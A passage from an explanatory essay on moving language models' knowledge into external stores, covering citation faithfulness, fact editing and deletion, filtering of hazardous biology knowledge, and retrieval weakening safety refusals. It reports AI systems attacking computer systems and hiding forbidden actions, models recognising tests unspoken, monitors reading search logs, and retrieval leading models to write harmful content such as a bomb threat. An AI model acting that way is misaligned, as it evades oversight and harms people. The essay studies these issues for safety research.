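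Drexler answered that designers could limit each agent's capacity. He thought the objection assumed a single agent that learns everything, whereas he expected many specialised services. Driving and housecleaning, for example, have something in common, but neither requires deep knowledge of quantum physics. He accepted that agents would still need opaque networks to act skilfully and converse fluently, and that an external knowledge store would complement these networks rather than replace them.

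Later experiments partly support both of them. Samuel and colleagues' models stored fewer facts when they could read those facts during training, as Drexler would expect. But the Metis-1.6 models hardly used the tables their designers gave them, and Houliston and colleagues' small models memorised facts they could have looked up whenever the facts were few enough to fit in their parameters.

The reader's objection is strongest when it concerns reasoning. VibeThinker-3B can solve olympiad problems with 3 billion parameters, so even a small network can do a lot of reasoning that people can't follow. Drexler largely concedes this in his reply. This limits how much an external knowledge store can improve safety, because the system would still plan and weigh evidence inside the opaque network.

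### Telling retrieved facts from remembered ones

A readable store can explain an answer only if the answer came from it. One way to check is to remove a passage and see whether the answer changes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines a score for this, where $d$ is a document and $c$ is a claim in the answer:

$$\text{CAS}(d, c) = \Pr(c \mid d \text{ present}) - \Pr(c \mid d \text{ removed})$$

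Suppose a model answers "Oasis" with a probability of 0.95 when it has a passage about the Boardwalk, and 0.15 when it doesn't. The passage's score is the difference, 0.80, which indicates a large effect. If the model's parameters already gave the answer a probability of 0.90 without the passage, the score would be only 0.05, even if the model took the name from the passage. The score is also low when two passages both contain the name, because removing one leaves the other. The score does correctly measure whether a conclusion would change without a document, which may be what matters to someone relying on a system for legal compliance.

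Another method is to alter the passage so that it contradicts the model's memory. If the altered passage says that Blur played first at the Boardwalk and the model answers "Blur", the passage has overridden that memory. Augenstein's group did this with facts that never change, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. They measured how much the meaning of a model's answers varied without a passage, and how far a conflicting passage shifted those answers. Developers had previously used a fact's popularity to predict when a model would need outside text. How often the fact changes was a better predictor of whether the passage would alter the model's answer.

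The group also studied real search results. Models relied more on passages that closely resembled the question, and on text from fact-checking sites, perhaps because it is direct and assertive. Whether a passage referred to outside sources had little to do with how much the models relied on it. A person checking the same passages might well care more about sources than tone, so reading the retrieved passages is a poor way to guess which one influenced the model's answer.

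How much a model relies on the passage or its memory also depends on the task. When checking claims, models often leaned towards the passage if it conflicted with their memory, but they relied more on memory for common-sense questions. The group compared many techniques for making models use passages better, from changing the prompt to intervening inside the network, and none was best overall. Augenstein concludes that researchers still poorly understand how and when these systems use retrieved text.

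### Faithful and unfaithful citations

Citations are supposed to show readers which sources a system used to produce a statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) counts a citation as faithful only if the cited source both supports the statement and influenced it. Most earlier studies had tested only for support.

Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from memory and then looks for a passage to cite. A model that has learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany might cite a passage just because it contains the word "Berlin", whether the passage states that fact or describes the city's nightlife.

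They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give answers with sources:

1. The model answers a question using five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers take a short phrase that has a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answers again. If it now cites the altered passage for that phrase, it was probably just matching words.

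The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

The 57% figure is how often a planted phrase led to a citation in one version of the test, with one model. It doesn't measure what share of the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, and *The Deterministic Horizon* repeats the figure as a finding about current systems.

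Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and three search agents trained from it. In one case, the Qwen model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead.

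The table shows how often the citation moved to a passage that the model had retrieved but not cited.

| Questions (citations that moved, %) | Qwen2.5 | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (also Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (also Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

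These rates are much lower than 57%, but the studies used different models and scoring. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, while Wallat and colleagues appear to have counted only those where the original phrase reappeared in the new answer.

Khan and Bhuyan also asked how often the model would have cited the altered passage without the planted words. For the results in the table, it never would have, because removing the words restores the original input and therefore the original answer. The comparison matters more for passages that the model already cites for another sentence. Without planting, the Qwen model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 100% of the time, because the researchers had chosen passages it was already citing. After planting, it cited them 79 to 90% of the time. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the right sentence, planting moved 11 to 20%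 of them.

Training the three search agents with rewards that depended mainly on correct answers didn't make their citations more faithful. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points. The only statistically clear difference was that R-Search did three points worse than the Qwen model on web pages. However, all the models received fixed passages, so the agents might cite differently when they search for themselves.

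A moved citation may not always be unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the planted words are in the altered passage, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They didn't check individual cases to see how often this explanation fits. The model may also have used the Ledger article the first time and followed the planted words only the second time. Conversely, a model whose citations never move could still be answering from memory. The test therefore shows that citations are easy to misdirect, but it doesn't measure how many are unfaithful in normal use.

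Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalising models during training when their citations follow planted words. That might make citations more faithful, or it might only teach a model to ignore words at the end of a passage, where the researchers always planted them.

### How a model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other, a method called activation patching, and measured the effect on its preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence:

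$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{irrelevant}}{\text{relevant} - \text{irrelevant}}$$

Each term is the strength of that preference in one run. A score of 1 means the copied part completely restored the preference for citing, and 0 means it had no effect.

One document read "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the question asked for Uganda's capital. The model appeared to mark "Uganda" in the document and carry the mark over to the same name in the question. Copying the internal state at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question was worded identically in both. The internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences, as it should have been if the model cited because it took the answer from the document. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model can decide whether to cite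 separately from producing the answer, largely by matching names.

The irrelevant documents were similar sentences about other subjects, so matching names was enough to identify the relevant one. A document about Uganda that didn't mention its capital would have been a harder test, and a larger model might rely more on the content.

Van Dort and Heuss also changed how often the model cited. Strengthening the components involved by 20% produced more than 90% of the missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening a narrower set of components removed 9 of 13 unjustified citations. These changes are useful for correcting errors, but a developer could also use them to make a model cite its sources more without relying on them more.

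### What a search log shows

A search log is more trustworthy than a citation as a record of what entered the context window. Software outside the model records each query and its results, so the log doesn't depend on what the model later writes about them.

Logs can also show when an agent is using its memory. Suppose someone asks in which city Oasis played its first concert, and the agent's first query is "Boardwalk club location". The question didn't mention the Boardwalk, and the agent hasn't retrieved any pages yet, so the name must have come from the weights. *LiveBrowseComp* traced queries in a similar way and found that agents often search for answers they have already guessed.

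But the log doesn't show why the agent relied on one page and dismissed another, or which possibilities it considered without searching. The agent may answer some questions from its parameters and never write a query about them. The log also lists the passages the retriever returned but not why they ranked above the rest, which people can't read from the embeddings.

An agent's written reasoning might fill some of these gaps if it were accurate. But Khan and Bhuyan cite a 2025 study, VERITAS, which found that the written reasoning of Search-R1 and ReSearch doesn't always match their searches, the text they retrieved or their answers.

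More capable models may also write down less of their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Moving facts out of the weights could partly offset this. A model can do a calculation without writing anything down, but it has to look up any fact it doesn't know, so a model with fewer memorised facts should leave a longer trail of queries. For example, an agent that planned to attack a particular program might have to look up that program's known flaws, and a monitor could notice that the search had nothing to do with the assigned task. The queries would be less useful to a monitor if the reasoning core still remembered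 many of the relevant facts, or if the agent's normal work gave it a reason to make similar searches.

### Readable text and stored vectors

A person can open a text store and check a particular passage, but can't read a large store in full. DeepMind estimated in its RETRO announcement that reading 2 trillion tokens nonstop would take 175 lifetimes. People would have to rely on samples, keyword searches or other AI systems to find false or dangerous material. Reading a passage also shows only what it says, and a model may interpret it differently.

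A store of vectors, such as Drexler's, would also need a way to translate them into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating the vectors inside a working model. One copy of the model learns to describe a vector in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. In Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped reveal cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output.

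The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, although they became more informative during training. Even a good description may omit something important. A translator that turned "first played at the Boardwalk" into "played at the Boardwalk" would keep most of the meaning but lose the answer to the question. Developers would also have to adapt the method to stored vectors, which would be especially difficult for learned lookup tables because unrelated phrases can share a row.

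Plain text is therefore the safer format for checking individual facts. But if translators keep improving, a model's internal state will also become easier to read directly, and the advantage of keeping facts outside the model will shrink.

### What remains to study in the weights

Much current interpretability research would still be necessary if most facts moved to an external store. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining how neural networks work. Lindsey writes that it now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar change by Google DeepMind's team.

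Lindsey's team has investigated incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its context influenced it. A readable store and a search log would help establish what the model had read, but they wouldn't explain why it attacked or hid what it had done.

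Some of the tools for this work could also help separate retrieved knowledge from memory. In the October 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe the J++ lens, which identifies concepts a model is using partway through its calculation. The lens is built from Jacobians, which measure how small changes in one part of a calculation affect a later part. An earlier version averaged Jacobians over many positions in a text, including some that gave very noisy results. The J++ lens groups similar internal states, calculates a Jacobian for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the earlier version.

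A researcher could place a question ahead of the retrieved passages and use such a lens to look for "Oasis" in the model's internal state before the model reads the passages. If the name were already there, the model would have recalled it from its weights. The researcher would still need a removal test to learn whether the passages affected the final answer.

Research on locating facts in the weights would probably become less important, at least for the rare facts that are most likely to move to an external store. It is also unclear where in the weights facts are held. Augenstein's group found that most of the neurons it examined were dispensable, which contradicts the common assumption that these neurons hold most of a model's knowledge. The group suspects that the attention weights hold part of it.

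The Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is more optimistic about neurons. Cammarata argues that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, partly because the last layer of an older image model was almost impossible to interpret. Cammarata found that ordinary design improvements made 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to understand, without changing the model's size or training data.

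Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. It is compatible with Augenstein's result, because each neuron may have a clear function without any single neuron being essential for a particular fact. If Cammarata is right, the weights are less opaque than advocates of external stores usually assume.

Moving facts into an external store would also require researchers to learn how the model's weights determine which passages it relies on. A model that looks up nearly everything would make this choice constantly, and it might do so by assessing the evidence or by matching names, as Llama-3.1-8B seems to do when it cites.

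## Correcting, deleting and withholding knowledge

Reading the knowledge in a system is more useful if people can also change it. They may want to correct an outdated fact or delete someone's personal details. Developers also want to withhold dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a virus more infectious, from people who might misuse it. How well these changes and restrictions work depends on where the system stores the knowledge.

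### Correcting one fact

Suppose a company replaces its chief executive, and a model still names the old one. If the model looks such facts up, someone can correct the record in seconds without changing any others, and the next lookup returns the new name. However, the model may not always follow the record. In the KARLA team's test with swapped facts, an ordinary model with the facts in its prompt failed to give the new answer 13% of the time.

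Retraining is much less efficient than retrieval. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) tested three models on 910 multiple-choice questions about events after the models were trained. Mistral 7B scored 48.1% at first, 50.4% after further training on the relevant Wikipedia text, and 58.8% when that training included ten paraphrases of each passage. It scored 87.5% without further training when it could retrieve the passages. Training on the original text alone lowered Llama 2's score from 35.3% to 21.9%. These models are old, and more intensive training, as in MeMo, works better but takes far more compute.

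Editing the weights directly is faster. The usual method looks at one layer of the network as the model reads the last token of "Acme". If $k$ is the vector entering part of that layer and $W$ is the weight matrix there, the output is $Wk$. The software searches for an output $v^*$ that would make the model name the new executive, then solves for a change to the weights that produces it:

$$(W + \Delta W)\,k \approx v^*$$

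The difficulty is that many other inputs pass through the same matrix, so the edit can alter them too.

Cai and colleagues apply a similar method to a learned lookup table, where an edit affects only text that uses the changed rows. But "who runs Acme" and "the head of Acme" have different words just before the company's name, so they use some different rows. EngramEdit deals with this in four steps:

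1. The model writes several wordings of the question.
2. The software finds a single change to the table's output that makes the model give the new answer under all of them.
3. It lists the rows that each wording uses, for a whole batch of facts at once.
4. It solves for the row changes that come closest to the output changes it needs, with a penalty for altering rows that other text is likely to use.

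The last step minimises

$$\|AU - B\|^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \|u_j\|^2$$

where $A$ records which rows each wording uses, $B$ holds the output changes needed, $u_j$ is the change to row $j$ (together these make up $U$), and $\lambda_j$ is the penalty on that row. In an invented example, a wording uses two rows whose changes should add up to 1. The penalty is 0.1 for the row of a rare phrase and 1 for the row of a common one. The best solution changes the rare row by 0.83 and the common row by 0.08, so most of the edit goes where few other sentences will use it.

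The researchers made 2,000 edits to a LongCat model using CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts, and compared several methods.

| Method | Edited questions (%) | Reworded questions (%) | Unrelated questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
| Editing expert weights (MoEEdit) | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Training table rows directly | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
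| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

Editing the expert weights taught the model nearly all the new facts but lowered its score on unrelated questions by 23 points, while EngramEdit lowered it by less than 2. EngramEdit's lead on reworded questions comes partly from its generated wordings, but it still beat direct training of the rows when both methods had those wordings.

The remaining errors occur mostly because rows are tied to phrases instead of facts. About 2% of the reworded questions used none of the rows changed for that fact, and these questions made up half of the failures on reworded questions. More than 92% of the new errors on unrelated questions involved a changed row. A database record is tied to a fact, so it avoids both problems as long as the model writes the right query.

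On questions that combine several facts, such as who is married to Acme's chief executive, EngramEdit did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning when the model answered immediately. When the model reasoned step by step in writing, EngramEdit was nearly three times as accurate as the best alternative, probably because the written steps contained phrases that make the model use the edited rows.

After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tests. That is encouraging for a company correcting a few thousand facts, but a busy store might change that many records in a day.

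### Repeated updates through the table

Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, tested whether a model could keep learning by changing only its table. Wu taught Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to form the correct grammatical endings of words in seven languages in turn, including Navajo and Northern Sami. Wu compared this with training a single adapter throughout, and with training a new adapter for each language and merging it into the main weights.

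To measure side effects, Wu ran the same mathematics and programming problems through the model before and after training. If $H$ contains the model's final internal states for those problems, the drift is

$$r = \frac{\|H_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{before}}\|}{\|H_{\text{before}}\|}$$

| Result after seven languages | Table only | One adapter | Merged adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift on mathematics | 26% | 97% | 64% |
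| Drift on programming | 15% | 39% | 35% |
| Mathematics problems solved, of 128 (71 before) | 68 | 32 | 94 |
| Programming problems solved, of 64 (51 before) | 55 | 52 | 55 |
| Correct word forms, all languages | 56.9% | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Rise in prediction error on earlier languages | 0.305 | 0.300 | 0.157 |

With table-only training, drift on mathematics reached 25% after the first language and then barely increased, because later updates largely cancelled earlier ones. With a single adapter, drift rose from 46% to 97%. The mathematics scores exaggerate the differences in ability, because many gains and losses came from whether the model gave its final answer in a readable format.

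The table was worse at learning than the adapters. In Northern Sami, it got 13 of 64 word forms right just after training, compared with 31 or 32 for the adapters. It also forgot earlier languages as much as the single adapter did. This was partly because every exercise used the same prompt template, so training on each new language rewrote the template's rows.

Wu concludes that developers should write new knowledge only into the table and solve the interference there. The evidence that this protects the rest of the model is fairly good, although it comes from one language order and one training run of each kind. The evidence that the table can absorb new skills is weak. The comparison with adapters was also uneven, because training on each language updated 8 to 24 million parameters in the table, while a full set of adapters has 2.79 billion.

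A follow-up, *Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026), made updates reversible by leaving the original table $T^0$ untouched and adding a separate patch $\Delta$, so the model reads $T^0 + \Delta$. Deleting the patch restores the original model exactly, and each user could have their own patch. A small network writes the patch as the model reads, without further training. However, after 35,000 writes on the same seven languages, the model got 12 fewer of the 448 test items right than before the writes. *User as Engram* (2026) also gives each user's facts their own addresses in a table, but it retrieves a fact only when the wording is almost identical.

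### Deleting a fact

Deleting a fact is harder to check than correcting one, because after a deletion the model has no new answer to give and should instead behave as if it had never learned the fact.

*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk et al., 2025) tests deletion with TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. The model must forget some of the authors, in this case 5% of the data, while remembering the rest. The deletion counts as successful if a statistical test can't distinguish the model's answers from those of a model that never saw the forgotten authors.

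The researchers removed the chosen authors' records from the Large Memory Language Model's database. The model then passed the test with no loss of other knowledge or general ability. NPO, a leading method for making ordinary models forget, needed extra training and made the ordinary model worse at other things.

The test favoured the database because it used invented authors. The model couldn't have read about them in pretraining, and its later training didn't penalise it for failing to predict the facts it could look up. Its prediction error on those facts stayed high throughout that training, so the weights probably stored very little about them, and the database held the only usable copy.

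The weights had learned more when the facts were real. Zhao and colleagues switched off the whole database of a 382-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model still completed 38.5% of short factual statements correctly, compared with 58.1% with the database and 52.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same text. On biographies, its share of correct claims fell from 31.9% to 12.8%, close to the ordinary model's 14.0%. So a model trained to look facts up still learned a good part of what an ordinary model of its size learns.

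The model may have guessed some of these answers, since a name can suggest a nationality. But the training leaves out only the values that the annotation software marked, and the same fact may appear unmarked in another sentence. Deleting a person's record from such a system ensures that the database no longer supplies it, but the model may still recall it.

Deletion is harder for models trained on the open web, which may retain a page's contents long after someone removes the page from the retrieval store. Deletion is reliable only if the developer kept the fact out of the training data, which is practical for a company's private files but much less so for facts that many websites repeat.

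### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

A developer who knows in advance which subjects are dangerous can try to keep them out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology that could be relevant to biological weapons. It used published questions about related but relatively harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

The filter has two stages. The first passes any training document that contains fewer than two terms from a list of technical terms, which another language model drew up from 24,453 biology documents. More than 90% of training documents passed at this stage. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it classifies as being about the unwanted subject. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document that fails the first stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing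 needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they filtered out text about an unwanted subject. Those models did no better than chance on that subject when they had to judge each possible answer separately, without comparing the options. Their scores on other subjects didn't noticeably drop.

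The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The researchers trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the missing material, over 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted relearning it better than any with safeguards added after training. Earlier safeguards of that kind had failed within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal state when a dangerous subject comes up. It quickly stopped working when the model was trained on unrelated Wikipedia text, but the same training had no effect on the filtered models.

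O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand training steps is not a large obstacle for someone who already has the hardware. They think good training material would be harder to get, since the dataset and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce.

The researchers then gave the models the missing information by letting them read, for each of 1,000 new questions, the abstract of a paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract, but no defence worked when the researchers combined the abstract with further training.

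This is close to a direct test of whether factual knowledge can be separated from reasoning. Filtering did separate them, at least for facts that a model only has to read off a page. The result is discouraging for safety, because a model that can use an external store well can also use dangerous documents well.

Filtering seems to become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) treated medicine as the unwanted subject and removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, which spares the harmless parts of a text. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

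These ratios compare each filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size. A larger filtered model may still know more about the subject than a smaller one, so the trend doesn't mean that filtered models will become harmless as they grow.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable weights

Filtering withholds knowledge from everyone, including researchers who need it to develop vaccines. Anthropic and its collaborators have therefore tried to confine that knowledge to a part of the weights that a developer can remove.

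In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with a small part of every layer reserved for biology. Text labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights. For text labelled as something else, the researchers temporarily set the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. Text with no clear label could change all the weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

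The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to recover what it had lost, the same as a strictly filtered model, compared with 13 million for a method that suppresses knowledge after training. The model also needed about 6% more computation to reach the same level of general knowledge.

Reserving weights for a subject is also less affected by labelling mistakes than filtering the training data. If a filter misses a biology article, the whole network learns from it. With reserved weights, an unlabelled biology article mostly changes the weights that already deal with biology.

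Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this to four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Their method, GRAM, gives each subject its own module of extra neurons in every layer. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module worked nearly as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and it worked better than filtering when only half of the data had labels.

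A vetted laboratory could then use a model with the virology module, while everyone else used the same model without it. But *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a real task. Some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them.

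*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a similar division for models that have already been trained. The method moves hazardous knowledge into a few removable experts and relies on the other experts gradually losing that knowledge. This would be much cheaper than training a new model, but it depends on the original copy disappearing, and methods applied after training have often only hidden knowledge instead of removing it.

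### Permissions and web search

External stores allow finer control than removable weights. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model on filtered data and connect it to a database of sensitive material only for trusted users. The company could set permissions for individual documents, withdraw them at any time and record who read what. GRAM's categories, by contrast, are fixed when training begins. *Position* (2026) includes such rules about information flow among the controls developers can apply to a deployed system, alongside controls on training data and weights.

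Permissions work only if the software checks them before the text enters the context window. A model that has read a restricted document may reveal it, even if instructed not to. Permissions also don't restrict knowledge that the core memorised, so they depend on filtering.

Critics doubt that filtering will keep working once models reason well and can search the web. Under Roland and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could keep learning and work out missing knowledge for themselves. Someone replied that the same question applies to data filtering, but argued that both would still help. If a user gave a model a lot of virology to read, the company running it could notice and step in before the model produced dangerous instructions. An attacker would also need more computing power, because the model would have to read or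 work out everything afresh.

O'Brien and colleagues also argue that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the same tool without the model. This is persuasive when one page contains the answer, but less so when a capable agent can find scattered papers, judge which ones matter and combine them, which a novice couldn't easily do. The open-book test didn't measure this ability, since it gave each model the right abstract and asked only for a fact in it.

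Filtering might also make an agent worse at searching. *LiveBrowseComp* found that agents did much worse when they couldn't guess the answer in advance, and a filtered model would be unable to guess the answer to any question about the missing subject. Better training in search could narrow this gap. None of these studies tested how much a strong model could work out without any documents.

The critics are therefore probably right about dangerous knowledge that is easy to find online, where filtering mainly adds delay and effort. They are less convincing about knowledge in restricted databases or unpublished practical know-how, which a search wouldn't find. Filtering is also more useful when a company runs the model itself, because the company can block searches and watch for suspicious ones, which nobody can do for a model running on an attacker's own computer.

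### What guarding the weights would protect

If a system keeps nearly everything in its weights, securing the weights protects both its knowledge and its ability to reason. If it has a small core model and an external store of knowledge, the core and the store have to be secured separately.

A thief who copied the core would get its ability to reason and could connect it to the web or another store. A small core would also be easier to steal. At two bytes per parameter, VibeThinker-3B takes up about 6 gigabytes, while the main network of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would take up about 1,100. A company might notice a terabyte leaving its data centre, but 6 gigabytes fits on a memory stick and could easily pass for ordinary traffic.

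The store would need its own protection, especially if it held restricted research or private records. Anyone can read stolen text, while stolen weights are useful only to someone who can run the model. More people would also need regular access to the store to update it, and a user with permission to ask questions could copy its contents a little at a time. A learned lookup table also contains parametric knowledge, so a company would have to guard it along with the weights.

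Releasing a core publicly would not release the contents of a private store, and the developer could still correct or close that store. But the developer couldn't recall the core, or stop people from training it further and giving it their own documents. Filtering would make further training more expensive but wouldn't stop the core from reading those documents. A developer deciding whether to release a small core would therefore need to consider what the core could do with the public web and any documents its users have, as well as what it remembers.

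## How retrieved text and stored notes change a model's behaviour

Moving facts out of a model's weights would leave most of its trained behaviour in the weights. After pretraining, developers train a model further to refuse dangerous requests, answer honestly and follow instructions, and this training adjusts the same weights that hold its parametric knowledge. Retrieved text and stored notes enter the context window when the model is in use. They don't change the weights, but they influence what the model writes next, so they can weaken a trained habit while they remain there.

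### Harmful questions and harmless documents

*Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* found that when RETRO's store contained no toxic text, its writing was slightly less toxic than an ordinary model's. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, a study for Bloomberg by An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), tested whether a clean store also keeps a model from answering harmful questions.

In one study, researchers put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, first with no documents and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was unsafe. Eight of the 11 models gave many more unsafe answers when they had documents. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Its unsafe answers covered 7 of 16 risk categories without documents and all 16 with them.

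Wikipedia probably didn't supply most of the dangerous information. When the researchers had two models check the retrieved paragraphs, only 5.3% of the sets contained anything harmful. The table shows how often some of the models gave unsafe answers in each case.

| Unsafe answers (%) | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
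| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Mistral-7B (version 0.3) | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |

Unsafe documents were far more likely than safe ones to produce an unsafe answer, but they were too rare to account for most of the increase. Of Llama-3-8B's 9.2% rate of unsafe answers, about 1.7 percentage points came from unsafe documents (0.053 × 31.5) and 7.5 from safe ones (0.947 × 7.9).

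An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found that the model sometimes put harmless information to a harmful use. It turned a passage about police tracking cars by GPS, for example, into advice on escaping a pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous details from its own weights, although the prompt had told it to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that the trained refusal often doesn't take effect because summarising sources looks so different from the examples in safety training. A single document was enough to change a model's behaviour, and adding more made it worse.

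Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows that a model can be good at using documents without becoming much less safe. It answered more harmless questions correctly than any other model and still gave very few unsafe answers. Gemma-7B is a weaker counterexample because it was bad at using documents. It refused to answer 22% of harmless questions even though the documents contained the answer.

One weakness of the comparison is that the prompt changed along with the documents. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) controlled for this with 346 harmful questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. It gave five small open models either no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same subject without the answer, or unrelated documents. All five models gave harmful answers most often when the documents contained the answer and least often when the documents were unrelated, so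 neither the prompt nor the extra length can be the main cause. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, correctly answered 6.4% of the harmful questions without documents, 41.3% with the answer supplied and 0.3% with unrelated documents. The last figure is weak evidence of safety, because models given unrelated documents often declined only on the grounds that the information wasn't there.

Documents that were on the right subject but lacked the answer had little effect on most of the models, which seems to contradict the Bloomberg study. The exception was Qwen-2.5-7B, which in one case refused to answer a question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents. Given related documents, it stated that they didn't contain the answer and then supplied one from its weights. The two studies' results may also differ because some of Bloomberg's "safe" paragraphs, such as the one about GPS, contained material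 that a model could misuse.

### Agents that search the web

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found a similar effect with web pages. Eight open models received harmful requests with or without the address of a page to read first. The models at least partly fulfilled 28.7% of requests without a page and 47.1% with one.

Even pages that warned against the harmful act made the models more compliant. On a scale from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), the average was 1.80 with no page, 1.72 with an unrelated page, 2.25 with a page that opposed the act and 2.91 with a page that directly helped. One model refused to write a bomb threat but wrote a detailed one after reading a fire warden's page about evacuating a building and reporting incidents. The page contained no threat to copy, so the details must have come from the model's weights. When the researchers masked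 the subject-specific words in such pages, the models went back to refusing.

Three models appear in both this study and *RAG-Safety-Bench*, and the results agree. Pages that opposed the act raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 1.97 to 2.90 but made little difference to Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B. The effect therefore seems to depend on the model's training. Nawal and colleagues found much smaller increases, of 0.07 to 0.09 points, in GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model, although two Gemini models rose by 0.39 and 0.61. All of these models are now old, and the results don't show how current ones would do.

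In those tests the researchers chose the page, but Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, studied agents that decide whether to search and what to search for. They also tried including searching in the safety training to make the agents safer. The table gives their results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. StrongREJECT contains plainly worded harmful requests, and WildTeaming contains requests disguised with tricks such as role-play.

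| Version of the model | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT (%) | Harmful answers, WildTeaming (%) | Correct answers, TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
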